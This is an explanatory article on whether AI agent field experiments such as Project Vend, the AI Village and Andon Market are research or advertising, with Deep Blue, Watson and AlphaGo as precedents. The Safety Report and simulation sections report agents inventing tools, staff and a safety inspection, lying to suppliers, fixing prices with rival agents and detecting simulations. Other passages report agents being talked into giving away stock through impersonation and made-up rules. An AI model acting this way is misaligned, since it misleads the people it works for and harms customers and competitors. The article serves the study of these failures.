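# Commercial and reputational incentives behind AI agent field experiments

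## What AI agent field experiments are, who runs them and who pays

An AI agent field experiment is a test in which an AI model with tools acts for days or months in a real setting, with real money or with people who did not design the test. The model is a large language model, like those behind Claude and ChatGPT, and the tools let it send email, search the web, change prices or spend from an account. Since 2025, companies and charities have publicly run tests in which agents have run shops in office lunchrooms, raised money for charity, organised a gathering in a park and managed the staff of a boutique. The organisations behind these tests sell AI models, sell tests of AI models or rely on donations, and all of them benefit from attention. Operators and critics disagree about whether that benefit affects what the experiments measure and what the public hears about them.

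### Field experiments, benchmarks and pilots

Much testing of AI models relies on benchmarks, which are fixed, repeatable tests that give each model a score. Some benchmarks simulate a business. Software plays the customers and suppliers, nobody loses money, and the tester can run the same year again with another model. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces one such simulation, lists others built around online stores, a supermarket and a vending machine, and notes that the score is mainly the money the business accumulates. A field experiment happens only once, with whatever customers turn up, but it is useful because they do things no designer thought to simulate. Anthropic, which develops Claude, described its office shop in *Project Vend* as the next step after a simulation, a way to see whether simulated results carry over to the physical world.

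A company runs a product pilot, by contrast, to find out whether customers will take something it already plans to sell. Anthropic wrote in *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up from December of that year, that its shopkeeping agent was not quite ready to run vending machines in other workplaces. Andon Labs, the San Francisco startup that built the shop with Anthropic and later opened a store of its own, likewise says it has no plans for a retail chain. Software built for an experiment can later be offered to others, though. In September 2026, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts, Andon Labs opened a waitlist for Pion, the platform on which it runs its own experimental businesses, and presented it as an agent that can run any company. The store was still open at the time.

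A developer is a company that trains and sells AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI. An evaluator is an outside organisation, commercial or nonprofit, that tests them. Both test a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest harness as a loop in which the model calls a tool, sees the result and calls another. The two founders of Andon Labs kept their harness basic, partly because a more elaborate one can favour some models over others. Anthropic, which calls the harness "scaffolding", attributed many of its first shop's failures to the lack of a good one. An agent's result therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and whoever controls the harness can change the result without changing the model.

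Model access means permission to use a model, whether through ordinary paid use, free credits or early private access. Months of paid use can be expensive. AI Digest, a small nonprofit team, budgeted $50,000 a year for model use under the most modest plan in its 2025 funding appeal, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*. Running its agents around the clock would have cost about $500,000 a year more, which the team suggested research credits from model providers could cover. A developer that gave credits on that scale would be funding tests of its own models.

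### From a simulated vending machine to a real one

The best-known shop experiments grew out of Vending-Bench, a simulation that Backlund and Petersson published in February 2025 to test whether a model can keep doing an easy job for a very long time. Each agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order by email, stock twelve slots, set prices and collect the cash. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies and generates the figures that a demand formula uses to calculate each day's sales. A run stops after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which includes cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

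Over five runs, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,217.93 and OpenAI's o3-mini with $906.86. A person who did the task once, for five hours, finished with $844.05, but one attempt by one person is a weak basis for comparison. Results also varied widely between runs. Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with.

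Andon Labs has since made the test harder. *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by the AI research group Epoch AI, describes a full simulated year with hostile suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final bank balance, and Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000. In another version, several models compete with each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covered one such round in August, in which Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, competing with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Vending-Bench is a benchmark and not a field experiment, because no version has real customers, but Project Vend adopted its design.

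Project Vend put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set prices and took requests from Anthropic employees over Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves, and the agent's instructions listed an hourly fee for that labour. The same company also played the wholesaler, without the agent's knowledge. The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes below cost, gave discount codes to nearly anyone who asked, and did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius, but that most of the failures looked fixable and AI middle managers were plausibly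 on the horizon.

The experiment used real goods and payments, but nearly all the customers worked for the company that made the model, many of them set out to trick it, and the supplier was a partner in the experiment. Andon Labs acknowledged a similar trade-off at its other sites, where constant attempts to fool the agents helped with safety testing but made the trials less realistic. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and their neighbours, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

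Phase two of Project Vend, the subject of Anthropic's December report, went better. Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added machines in New York and London and another in San Francisco. Claudius got customer-management software, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. A second agent acted as chief executive and a third designed merchandise. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic gave much of the credit to a rule that the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and suspected that the chief executive agent had not helped.

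It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better models, because the instructions, the tools, the number of sites and the customers' behavior also changed. Anthropic noted that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. A benchmark would have kept these conditions constant. The agents also still needed a great deal of human support, both to deliver goods and to get them out of bad deals.

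### A charity drive and a shop on the street

AI Digest, a project of the US charity Sage, ran a looser experiment called the AI Village. In the spring of 2025 it gave four agents a computer each, a shared group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. Working two hours a day for about a month, the agents raised about $2,000, with $1,481 going to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium. Members of the public could talk to the agents and sometimes drew them off task, while human moderators helped them when they got stuck. AI Digest replaced models as newer ones came out, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed from start to finish, so nobody can credit the total to one model. It is also unclear from the total why people gave, and some may have donated because they found the agents interesting.

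The project continued with other goals. AI Digest's *Village blog* includes reports on a contest between agent-run merchandise stores and on an event that brought 23 people to a park. Joel Becker, who directed money to the project, saw more scientific promise in it than most donors did. But he wrote in a comment on the 2025 appeal that it was unclear what to learn from the Village, because the effective sample was tiny and he did not know how far to trust the set-up.

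In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. According to Observer, the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first and on Claude Fable 5 by July, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The agent picked the stock, set the prices and hours, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs both workers and guarantees their pay.

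The business results so far are poor. In the first weeks, Luna estimated monthly costs of about $14,300 against revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), which relays German press reports, put total revenue after five months at about $20,000, or some $4,000 a month, with a little over $60,000 of the fund left. Andon Labs says it never expected a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026).

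It is also unclear how much of the shop the agent runs. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the company's businesses have no human decision-makers. But in the summer, Luna recommended dismissing a worker only after Andon Labs had told it to look up its own attendance policy, and people at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview that Slashdot excerpted, that he almost felt he was running the store himself while the AI kept a checklist.

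### Who pays whom

| Experiment | Operator | Who pays | Who supplies the model | Who wrote the public account | What the operator sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Anthropic with Andon Labs | Staff buy the goods; Anthropic's reports give no split of the other costs | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic: use of Claude. Andon Labs: evaluations |
| Vending-Bench (simulated) | Andon Labs | Andon Labs, an investor-backed startup; any outside share is unclear | Several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Andon Labs | Evaluations |
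| AI Village | AI Digest, part of the charity Sage | Donors, among them Open Philanthropy | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | AI Digest | Nothing; it publishes for free |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Anthropic, for a fee | Andon Labs, and reporters who visit | Evaluations; it also offers Pion, in preview |

At Andon Market, the evaluator, Andon Labs, is a customer of Anthropic. By etailment's figures, it owes Anthropic about $20,000 for five months of Claude, roughly as much as the shop took in. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) called the shop "Anthropic-backed", but other accounts describe money going the other way. The rent alone comes to $270,000 over the full lease, so Andon Labs has committed far more than it gave the agent.

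The ventures are easy to confuse because they share a history. Claudius named its office business "Vendings and Stuff", and News Anyway reported that a company of that name, fully owned by Andon Labs, is now the parent of Andon Market. The store also has a publicity channel written in the agent's voice. One post, *On Running a Real Business*, contrasts the store's real lease and employees with the simulation that Andon Labs could have built instead.

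### A motive is not a finding

In all four cases the operator wrote the main public account and had reasons to prefer one kind of account over another. Researchers in other fields call the tendency of studies to favour whoever pays for them sponsorship bias, and it is reasonable to worry about it here. Incentives to slant a result are common and easy to point out, but proving that someone slanted one requires a gap between what happened and what they published, such as a run left out of the average, a sponsor's edits to a draft, a harness tuned to one company's model, or paid tests that come out better than unpaid tests of the same systems.

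A Claude model topped Andon Labs' first ranking in February 2025, and by the end of March another Claude model was running a shop in Anthropic's office with Andon Labs' help. A suspicious reader could see the ranking as a favour to a future partner, but the dates also fit Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to test agents on long-running work and found a benchmark that did so. A rerun by someone with no ties to either company would be meaningful evidence. Epoch AI lists the later version of the benchmark, but this isn't an independent rerun because it takes its scores from Andon Labs' public leaderboard.

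Unflattering results need the same care. Anthropic published its own model's losses, which a company interested only in praise would be unlikely to do, but a funny failure can also bring a developer good press. Backlund told Observer that a focus on failures hides how capable the agents are, and that their capability is "what we want to show". That aim does not affect the accuracy of any particular number. It would be difficult to falsify sales figures at Andon Market, where monitors on the shop floor display sales to the dollar and a visiting SFGate reporter described the monitors in print. An operator has much more freedom in deciding what to test, how much human help to mention and which episodes to write up.

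There are three competing views of these experiments. The operators see them as research into how agents fail, done before companies depend on them. Others see them as advertising. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote for the local news site SFist that Andon Market had no clear purpose except as a marketing tool for the startup behind it, and conceded that his coverage was helping to promote it. The third view is that, whatever the operators intend, the main effect of each shop or fundraiser is to make autonomous agents seem a little more normal.

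## The case that the experiments are research

Anthropic gave economic and safety reasons for Project Vend. A model is worth more if it can work for days or weeks without a person stepping in, and the company cannot tell whether it can from the data it already collects on individual conversations. On safety, Anthropic wrote that an AI able to improve itself and earn money without human help would be "a striking new actor in economic and political life", and that research like this helps it prepare for one. It also noted that criminals could use a competent shopkeeping agent to finance themselves.

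Andon Labs forecasts that AI-run businesses are "coming regardless" and would rather run them first while monitoring every interaction, according to its launch text, which Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes. In a blog post quoted by RetailWire, its founders wrote that software will probably replace the managers of manual workers before the workers themselves, because robotics has lagged. Petersson wrote in *AI Safety as a YC Startup* that artificial general intelligence is likely enough within five years to be worth acting on, and admitted that he might believe this because he wants to be someone who does. Even if the company's forecast is right, running these businesses first helps other people only if they can see the results of the monitoring.

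Petersson also wants to change how people think about AI. Most people think of it as chatbots, he told the newsletter Sources for *What happens when AI runs a store*, and he wants a real-world example to point to. AI Digest has a similar aim, and promises in its funding appeal to help people understand AI "viscerally" by showing rather than telling, with takeaways accurate enough to help them predict what AI will do. It hopes to reach policy professionals as well as the educated public, and reported that a panel had shown congressional staffers a video of the AI Village.

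The Village's donors disagreed about whether it was discovering anything new or only teaching people what was already known. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who gave $100,000, argued in *My pitch for the AI Village* that it was a "qualitative benchmark" of what agents can do and tend to do. Benchmarks usually give an agent a well-defined problem, he wrote, whereas the Village shows how agents cope when nobody breaks the goal into steps and they can recruit people to help. Kokotajlo disclosed that the Village was in large part his own idea. Joel Becker hoped the Village would succeed as science, but wrote on AI Digest's appeal page that it was not yet doing a great job at it.

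### The Safety Report of August 2025

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) is the fullest record of misbehavior in the office shops. Staff could still read almost every customer conversation, but not all the agents' reasoning and messages to each other, so other models scanned those for trouble. Andon Labs also told the agents that nobody else could see the notes in their private notebooks, and then read them. The models scanning in real time received only a small window of messages and often could not verify an agent's statements.

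The main finding was that the agents were too accommodating. During a "Happy Hour" promotion, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When someone asked whether the promotion was viable, the agent calculated that it had promised about $493,000 in goods for $40 in revenue, and asked Andon Labs for guidance.

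Other agents made things up. One running on GPT-5 described a tool for filling Amazon carts that it did not have, and when Backlund pressed it, gave the tool a name and a list of inputs. Petersson asked another, running on OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b, who made sure its prices were fair. It described a pricing team and then named four members, none of whom existed. Its reasoning log includes a note that it must not fabricate real names, followed a few lines later by the invented names. The same model gave findings and a link for a monthly safety inspection, but no document of the inspection existed.

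Andon Labs also found that agents talking to each other drifted into grandiose language, so much that some stopped using their tools efficiently. It saw no agent resist shutdown or try to collect sensitive information from customers. The company concluded that agents are not ready to manage businesses over long periods without substantial guardrails.

These are case reports, which can show that a failure happens but not how often. Five of the eight examples feature Claude Sonnet 4, but Andon Labs doesn't say how long it ran each of the six models, so readers can't tell whether Claude misbehaved more than the others.

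It is unclear whether anyone outside Andon Labs has acted on the Safety Report. Anthropic described similar all-night exchanges between agents in its December account of Project Vend, but the two documents probably draw on some of the same machines. There is clearer evidence that outsiders use the testing Andon Labs does for developers. According to Latent Space's *Reality*, the company was the only outside evaluator with its own section in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports tests of the model at its release.

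### Failures that need real people

The operators' main scientific argument is that some failures appear only with real money and real people. Several incidents support the claim about people. Andon Labs' software identified Slack users to the agent only by name, so pranksters made profiles identical to an employee's and persuaded the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. In phase two of Project Vend, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price. Claudius and its chief executive agent were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested using a high-speed oven. Staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode in it. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) relayed the company's own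 account of the eggs.

Hiring gave the agents another way to fail, and it produced a reaction that a simulated applicant could not have given. A worker at Andon Market told Sources that Luna revealed it was an AI only toward the end of her phone interview, and that she found this jarring.

But the three fabrications in the Safety Report came when the founders of Andon Labs questioned agents over Slack, and they could have happened without a working shop. Simulations have also exposed serious misconduct. In Vending-Bench, according to Sources, Claude models lied to suppliers, invented rival quotes and fixed prices with competing agents far more often than other developers' models did. Andon Labs can make that comparison because it runs the simulation hundreds of times.

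A model may detect that it is in a simulation, a problem that a real shop avoids. Petersson complained that when his company tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, the model had access to the real date and so detected the simulation.

The use of real money seems to have mattered less than the involvement of real people. A person had to approve purchases, so Andon Labs never ordered the MacBooks, and the loss on the Happy Hour credits was mostly on paper. Human review also stopped an agent's email to MIT about licensing algorithms. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the site of its investor Y Combinator, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage", yet people in the loop prevented some of the worst outcomes in the company's own report.

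### Money, access and the need to know

A second argument is that only organisations with funds and model access can run these tests. Some of the tests are expensive. Kokotajlo expected his $100,000 to extend the Village's working day from two hours to about eight, and the project also needed full-time engineers. Andon Market required a lease that few academics could sign.

Special access matters less, because AI Digest ran the Village on models that anyone could pay to use, and Andon Labs pays Anthropic for the model in its shop. A university department could probably afford a fridge, an iPad and a few months of Claude, though it might struggle to find hundreds of customers as eager to break the system as the staff of AI companies. The access argument explains why there are few such experiments, but not why a developer has to be involved. If outsiders can't repeat an experiment, the operator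 has more reason to release the logs.

Anthropic's stronger argument is that a company selling agents needs to know how they fail. A business whose agent gives away its stock will stop paying for the agent. Anthropic suspected that many of Claudius's errors came from training models to be helpful, and it tried several remedies. After it added the chief executive agent, discounts fell by about 80%. Anthropic also reported unfavorable results that an advertisement would have left out. Refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

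Commercial and research interests differ when an agent's bad behavior is profitable. A price cartel hurts other people but may enrich the business whose agent joins it, so that customer has little reason to complain. Petersson told Sources that Anthropic took the cartel results seriously and "wanted to fix it". His company mainly tests models for developers, so he has an incentive to speak well of them. Vending Times was still reporting collusion in the August 2026 round of the simulation, in which a newer Claude model competed.

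Some people in AI safety object to the overlap because knowing where agents fail helps developers build more capable ones. One reader of Kokotajlo's pitch replied that capability tests probably do net harm unless developers are prevented from using them as targets. Kokotajlo shared the worry, but he thought the companies already had so much hype that a little more would not matter. He was betting that a better-informed public would make better decisions. This objection concerns the research's consequences, and it would be weak if the experiments taught developers nothing.

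Operators don't need to publish to learn how their agents fail, so a desire to learn does not explain why they publish. Their willingness to publish unflattering results is stronger evidence that the experiments are research. The Safety Report names Anthropic and OpenAI models in embarrassing transcripts, although Andon Labs sells evaluations to developers. Anthropic also gave Claudius to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, a setting it did not control. According to Slashdot, reporters there manipulated the agent into giving away its entire inventory. A company that cared only about looking good would not have taken that risk unless it expected to benefit from failure as well.

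Still, operators choose which failures to describe and how to explain them. When Anthropic said most of Claudius's early failures were fixable, readers had to trust its diagnosis, though phase two later partly confirmed it.

### Luna answers the stunt charge

When Andon Market was thirteen days old, commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, were calling it a stunt, and one had asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's. Luna replied in *On Running a Real Business*. It did not supply the logs, but it listed the kinds of decision it made and gave examples from that week, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that it said no human had approved first.

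Luna then wrote in the post that what mattered was whether it owned the outcomes, and that if the store failed, "it's my failure". That is hard to reconcile with how the shop works. Axios reported that the shop's backers would cover rent and operations for three years, without pressure to make a profit. Andon Labs bears the losses and can replace the model at any time. By July, it had replaced the model that accepted responsibility in April.

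Luna conceded that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI, and that this would not sustain a three-year lease. The concession fairly answers one of the criticisms and is more candid than most corporate publicity.

When a company defends a product, reporters can normally question the person who wrote the defence and hold that person to it. Luna, the product, wrote this one, and readers cannot tell how far staff prompted or edited the text. Andon Labs therefore gets a reply to its critics that nobody at the company has to sign. The Safety Report also gives a reason to doubt the post, since it describes some agents inventing plausible answers when the founders asked how they worked. Although the post is useful evidence of how an agent describes itself, it is poor evidence of who runs the shop. Luna's account of its own autonomy may be accurate, but it needs checking against records.

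Petersson, one of the founders, has also answered the charge himself, telling Good Morning America that they wanted to show current capabilities and measure failures that developers might remove from later models. The reporter from Sources, who visited partly to find out whether the shop was a stunt, decided that it was partly one. He learned that Andon Labs makes customers call Luna to complete a purchase because it wants them to experience checking out with an AI, not because the technology requires it. That makes sense for a demonstration, but in an experiment on whether an AI can run a profitable shop, the extra step makes it harder to buy things and harder to interpret the sales figures.

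### What the research view predicts

If research is the main purpose, operators should publish bad results promptly, repeat their runs and release data. Of these, they have done best on promptness. Anthropic described Claudius's spring losses in June 2025, and Andon Labs' account of the eggs in Stockholm was public by early May 2026, soon after the café opened. When the Safety Report was released, Petersson wrote that his company intended to share alarming incidents periodically, and outsiders can check whether it does.

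Repeat runs are scarcer. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Petersson said Andon Market would switch models as new ones came out and always try to use the best. That suits a shop, but a researcher comparing models would want to test the old and new ones under the same conditions. Kokotajlo likened the Village to a chart of pictures that successive versions of the image generator Midjourney made from one prompt. The pictures can be compared because the prompt stays the same, whereas the Village's goals have kept changing. The closest thing to a controlled comparison was at the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters could test the set-ups from both phases of Project Vend.

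The Village is the most open with its data, since anyone can watch the agents live. Anthropic has published charts, excerpts and part of Claudius's instructions. The Safety Report's transcripts are anonymised and sometimes shortened. Andon Labs says it monitors every interaction at its shop, so it should have most of the log that the Hacker News commenter asked for. Publishing even one redacted week of that log would let outsiders count how often a person stepped in.

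## The case that the experiments are advertising, with Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo as precedents

In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described its newsroom's weeks with Claudius. The writer and engineer Ploum (2025), in *Prepare for That Stupid World*, called the story "pure advertising" for both the newspaper and Anthropic, even though the reporters appeared to embarrass the company. Ploum noted that people had to stock the vending machine and customers had to collect their own snacks, so the chatbot only made a century-old device more expensive and less reliable. He also thought that the newspaper's video flattered the reporters, who never challenged the man from Anthropic, and that viewers would conclude that AI was funny and needed more work.

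His complaint about usefulness is the weaker one, because Anthropic picked vending for its simplicity and reasoned that if a model could not run a vending business, AI management of companies was still some way off. His complaint about the reporters is harder to dismiss, since a newspaper that gets a popular video from an experiment has its own reasons to cooperate.

Rob Barry, the *Journal*'s director of data journalism, made up a company rule, told Claudius it was breaking the rule, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) commented, "I assume Anthropic knew this would happen." Anthropic's own staff had already talked an earlier Claudius into giving goods away. If so, the company learned little from the result. But it had since changed the model and added a supervising agent, and it could not have been sure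 how those changes would hold up in a newsroom.

Barmann made a similar criticism in SFist, remarking that Andon Market had no clear purpose except marketing. A company that chose an experiment because people would watch can be advertising even if it reports every sale accurately.

### How a demonstration sells

Earned media is press and social media coverage that a company gets without buying advertising space. It is cheap, and readers tend to trust a reporter more than an advertisement, but the company loses control of the message. Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism (*Anthropic Let an AI Agent Run a Small Shop*) that Project Vend seemed to demonstrate just how bad AI is at managing things. The trade article *Will AI replace traditional vending* described a harsh response from the business and technology press.

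Even so, some of the company's message reached readers. The Decoder reported the shop's losses but also Anthropic's view that, with better tools, such agents could do real business tasks around the clock and at lower cost. After the later phase went better, the same trade article quoted Anthropic's Graham as saying that Claudius or a model like it could probably one day "make you a lot of money". Readers would have been more suspicious of either claim in a paid advertisement.

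Economists offer a second explanation, that a demonstration works as a signal. Michael Spence argued in 1973 that employers can learn about an applicant's ability from a degree, even if the studies were useless, because able people find a degree easier to get. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, because a customer cannot tell from a sales pitch whether an agent will behave well for three months. A developer that lets strangers attack its agent for weeks takes a risk that a developer with a hopeless agent would avoid. Investors and job applicants, who also judge the company from outside, can use the same signal.

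Expense alone does not make a good signal. Andon Labs' three-year lease shows that the company has money and confidence, but a company with a much worse agent could sign the same lease. It would have more trouble once the shop opened, because reporters could walk in on any day and see how the shop was doing. A signal is also informative only about the ability on display, so buyers who care about a different ability may learn nothing from it.

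The company also chooses which experiments to stage. A developer might learn more about office work from an agent that reconciles invoices than from one that sells tungsten cubes, but few people would watch the invoice experiment. Outsiders can't easily detect this selection, because the dull experiments are either never run or never published. Earlier showcases are more informative, since enough time has passed to see when companies ended them, what they published and whether their claims held up.

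### Deep Blue

IBM hired Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell in 1989 to build a chess computer, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. In February 1996, Deep Blue lost a six-game match to world champion Garry Kasparov, 4–2. An improved version won the rematch in New York in May 1997, 3½–2½.

IBM spent about $5 million staging the return match, according to Shenoy's newspaper report from that week, *Kasparov Lost To Ibms Deep Blue Supercomputer*. Alterio (2007), in *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later*, gives the same sum as the cost of the whole feat, but it can hardly include eight years of salaries and chip design. The prize fund was $1.1 million, of which IBM won back $700,000. Ticket sales brought in at most $75,000, since the auditorium held up to 500 people at $25 each for six games.

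IBM's return on the match came from free publicity. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reported that the company valued this at $500 million, twice its estimate for the 1996 match. *Blue funk*, a chess column in the *Spectator* (Keene, 1997), cited experts who put the value at $200 million. Even the lower estimate is 40 times what IBM spent on staging the match.

Neither account explains how anyone arrived at these sums. Publicists have often valued coverage at what the same space or airtime would cost as advertising. That method can value a hostile article as highly as a friendly one, and it doesn't measure whether the coverage sold any computers. The web figures are also uncertain. Shenoy reported a million hits a day on the match site, while Keene reported 22 million in the final hour of play. The publicity was almost certainly worth far more than $5 million, but it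 is unclear how much more.

IBM's share price rose by more than $4 after Deep Blue won the second game and by more than $10 over the match, to a record high. Shenoy saw a note in the press room telling people to buy IBM on Monday morning. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* credits the publicity with adding billions to the company's value and says that supercomputer sales boomed. None of these accounts separates the match's effect from whatever else moved the shares that month. The evidence that people remembered the machine is better. About half the respondents to a poll three years later recognised its name, according to Foresight Institute's *Deep Blue leaves an indelible impression*.

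The Deep Blue match served both IBM's desire for attention and Hsu's curiosity as a researcher. Michelle Sawatka, who worked on the match for IBM's public relations agency, told PR News, in *Deep Blue Publicity Roll to Continue?*, that the interest IBM expected was "the main reason IBM did this", though a publicist may be inclined to think so. Hsu described his own reason in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005). As a graduate student, before he joined IBM, he saw a chess machine built at Bell Labs and wondered what would happen if someone made it a thousand times faster.

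The team did publish its science, in *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). Thirty processors explored the first few moves of each line of play and passed the resulting positions to 480 chess chips, which searched further and scored the positions they reached on about 8,000 features. After the loss in 1996, the team decided that the machine searched well enough but scored positions poorly, and spent most of the following year improving the scoring.

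Newspapers reported that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and IBM still gives that figure. The paper reports an average of 126 million for the longer searches of the 1997 match. Speeds close to 200 million were typical in quiet positions, and the highest sustained speed was 330 million. The publicised figure was not false, but it reflected favourable conditions, and the full account, which included the average, came four years after the match.

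The dispute over the logs began with the second game. Deep Blue made a quiet bishop move when it had a chance to win material, and Kasparov could not believe a computer had found it. He suggested that people might have been helping the machine and asked for printouts of its calculations. Two weeks after the match, he still had not received a complete set.

The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat had an innocent explanation. Deep Blue first scored a queen move highest, but the score fell as it searched further, and it took about 15 minutes instead of the usual three to settle on an alternative. This fits a rule that Campbell and colleagues later published, which let the machine keep searching for up to roughly a third of its remaining time when the score of its top move fell sharply. Hsu also recalled that a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, had taught the team the value of lining up rooks behind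 a pawn before opening the file, and that the chips rewarded this kind of play in the second game.

This makes the accusation of cheating unlikely, but Kasparov needed the logs to check it. IBM later published logs online. IBM was both his opponent and the match's sponsor, so, as Schaeffer and Plaat pointed out, it was paying everyone who was supposed to be impartial. They did not doubt the officials' honesty, and they noted that the arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won.

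Kasparov asked for a third match of ten games, run by an independent organiser, and for the logs of ten earlier games in advance. IBM refused, as Keene had bet it would, and retired Deep Blue from chess. Its spokesman said the company had climbed Everest and it was time to move on. Kasparov compared IBM to an investor whose rule is "take your profits and run", and said the decision showed that the company's talk of a scientific experiment was false.

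Hsu was planning a machine a hundred to a thousand times faster when IBM cancelled the project, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Chess, China, and Education* (2005). He told the Computer History Museum that another match had become less likely because the press was less interested in a settled question. In a rematch, IBM would have risked its claim to have beaten the champion, and even a win would have brought it less coverage.

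A company that can stop when it is ahead will usually finish ahead, even if its machine is no better than the human champion. Suppose the two are equally strong, so that each match is a coin toss, and the company plays a second match only if it loses the first. It will finish on a win three times out of four. This example leaves out Deep Blue's great improvement between its matches, but it shows why one narrow victory over six games proved less than the headlines implied. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played the better chess, and that the machine had yet to show it could beat other grandmasters.

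IBM would not repeat Deep Blue's win, but other people eventually did. In 2006 a program called Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, then the world champion, and Alterio reported that by the following spring anyone could buy the home version for $137.50. IBM had been right that computers could beat the best human players, but the public learned how secure that result was from commercial software rather than from Deep Blue.

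### Watson

Hsu recalled that IBM took care not to describe Deep Blue as artificial intelligence. The company was bolder with Watson, its next famous machine. According to Perficient's *How will the sale of Watson affect healthcare* (2022), David Ferrucci of IBM proposed in 2006 to build a system to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* as a way to advance natural language processing. In February 2011 Watson beat two of the show's greatest champions with a score of $77,147 and won the $1 million first prize.

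The research was genuine, and Ferrucci's team described Watson's design in *AI Magazine* before the broadcast. IBM also let a few outsiders play against Watson. About two weeks after the show, Congressman Rush Holt beat it in an untelevised exhibition in Washington.

Watson's marketing was much larger. Watson chatted with Serena Williams and Bob Dylan in television advertisements, and people inside IBM hoped it would drive profits for decades, according to The New York Times' *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson* (2023). In 2013 IBM announced Watson's first commercial use, in decisions about lung cancer treatment at a New York hospital. Two years later it founded Watson Health to apply the technology to problems such as prescribing treatment for cancer and diabetes (Cordon and Kaboli, 2022).

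By 2018 more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson, according to MM+M, a magazine for healthcare marketers. The division brought in nearly $1 billion and made no profit. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of it to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The encyclopedia entry *IBM Watson* puts the division's cost at $4 billion and its sale price at $1 billion. IBM's shares were also more than 10 percent below their level at the time of the quiz, though the company's poor position in cloud computing could alone explain that.

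Quiz questions have agreed answers, and there are thousands of old ones to practise on. Choosing a cancer treatment is a different kind of problem, and the data are harder to get. The analyst Rob Enderle told AIwire (2022) that the main difficulty was access to the medical information needed for a proper diagnosis. Watson's victory was good evidence of its ability at quizzes, but IBM used it to sell a cancer treatment product. Customers could draw the wrong conclusion without anyone falsifying a result, because IBM gave the product the same name as the quiz champion and advertised it widely.

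### AlphaGo and OpenAI Five

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, 4–1 in Seoul. DeepMind gave the $1 million prize to charity and says more than 200 million people watched. The match was at least as much of a show as Deep Blue's. It also helped Google more directly. Two months later the company announced the specialised chips AlphaGo had run on, and it later rented such chips to cloud customers.

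DeepMind, however, published AlphaGo's method in *Nature* in January 2016, about six weeks before the match in Seoul. One neural network proposed promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search program combined the two. IBM's team, by contrast, had prepared for Kasparov in secret. Campbell himself told the publication AI Business that machine learning had driven most of the progress in AI since Deep Blue. IoT World Today's *25 Years Ago Today* (2022), which quotes him, gives AlphaGo as an example.

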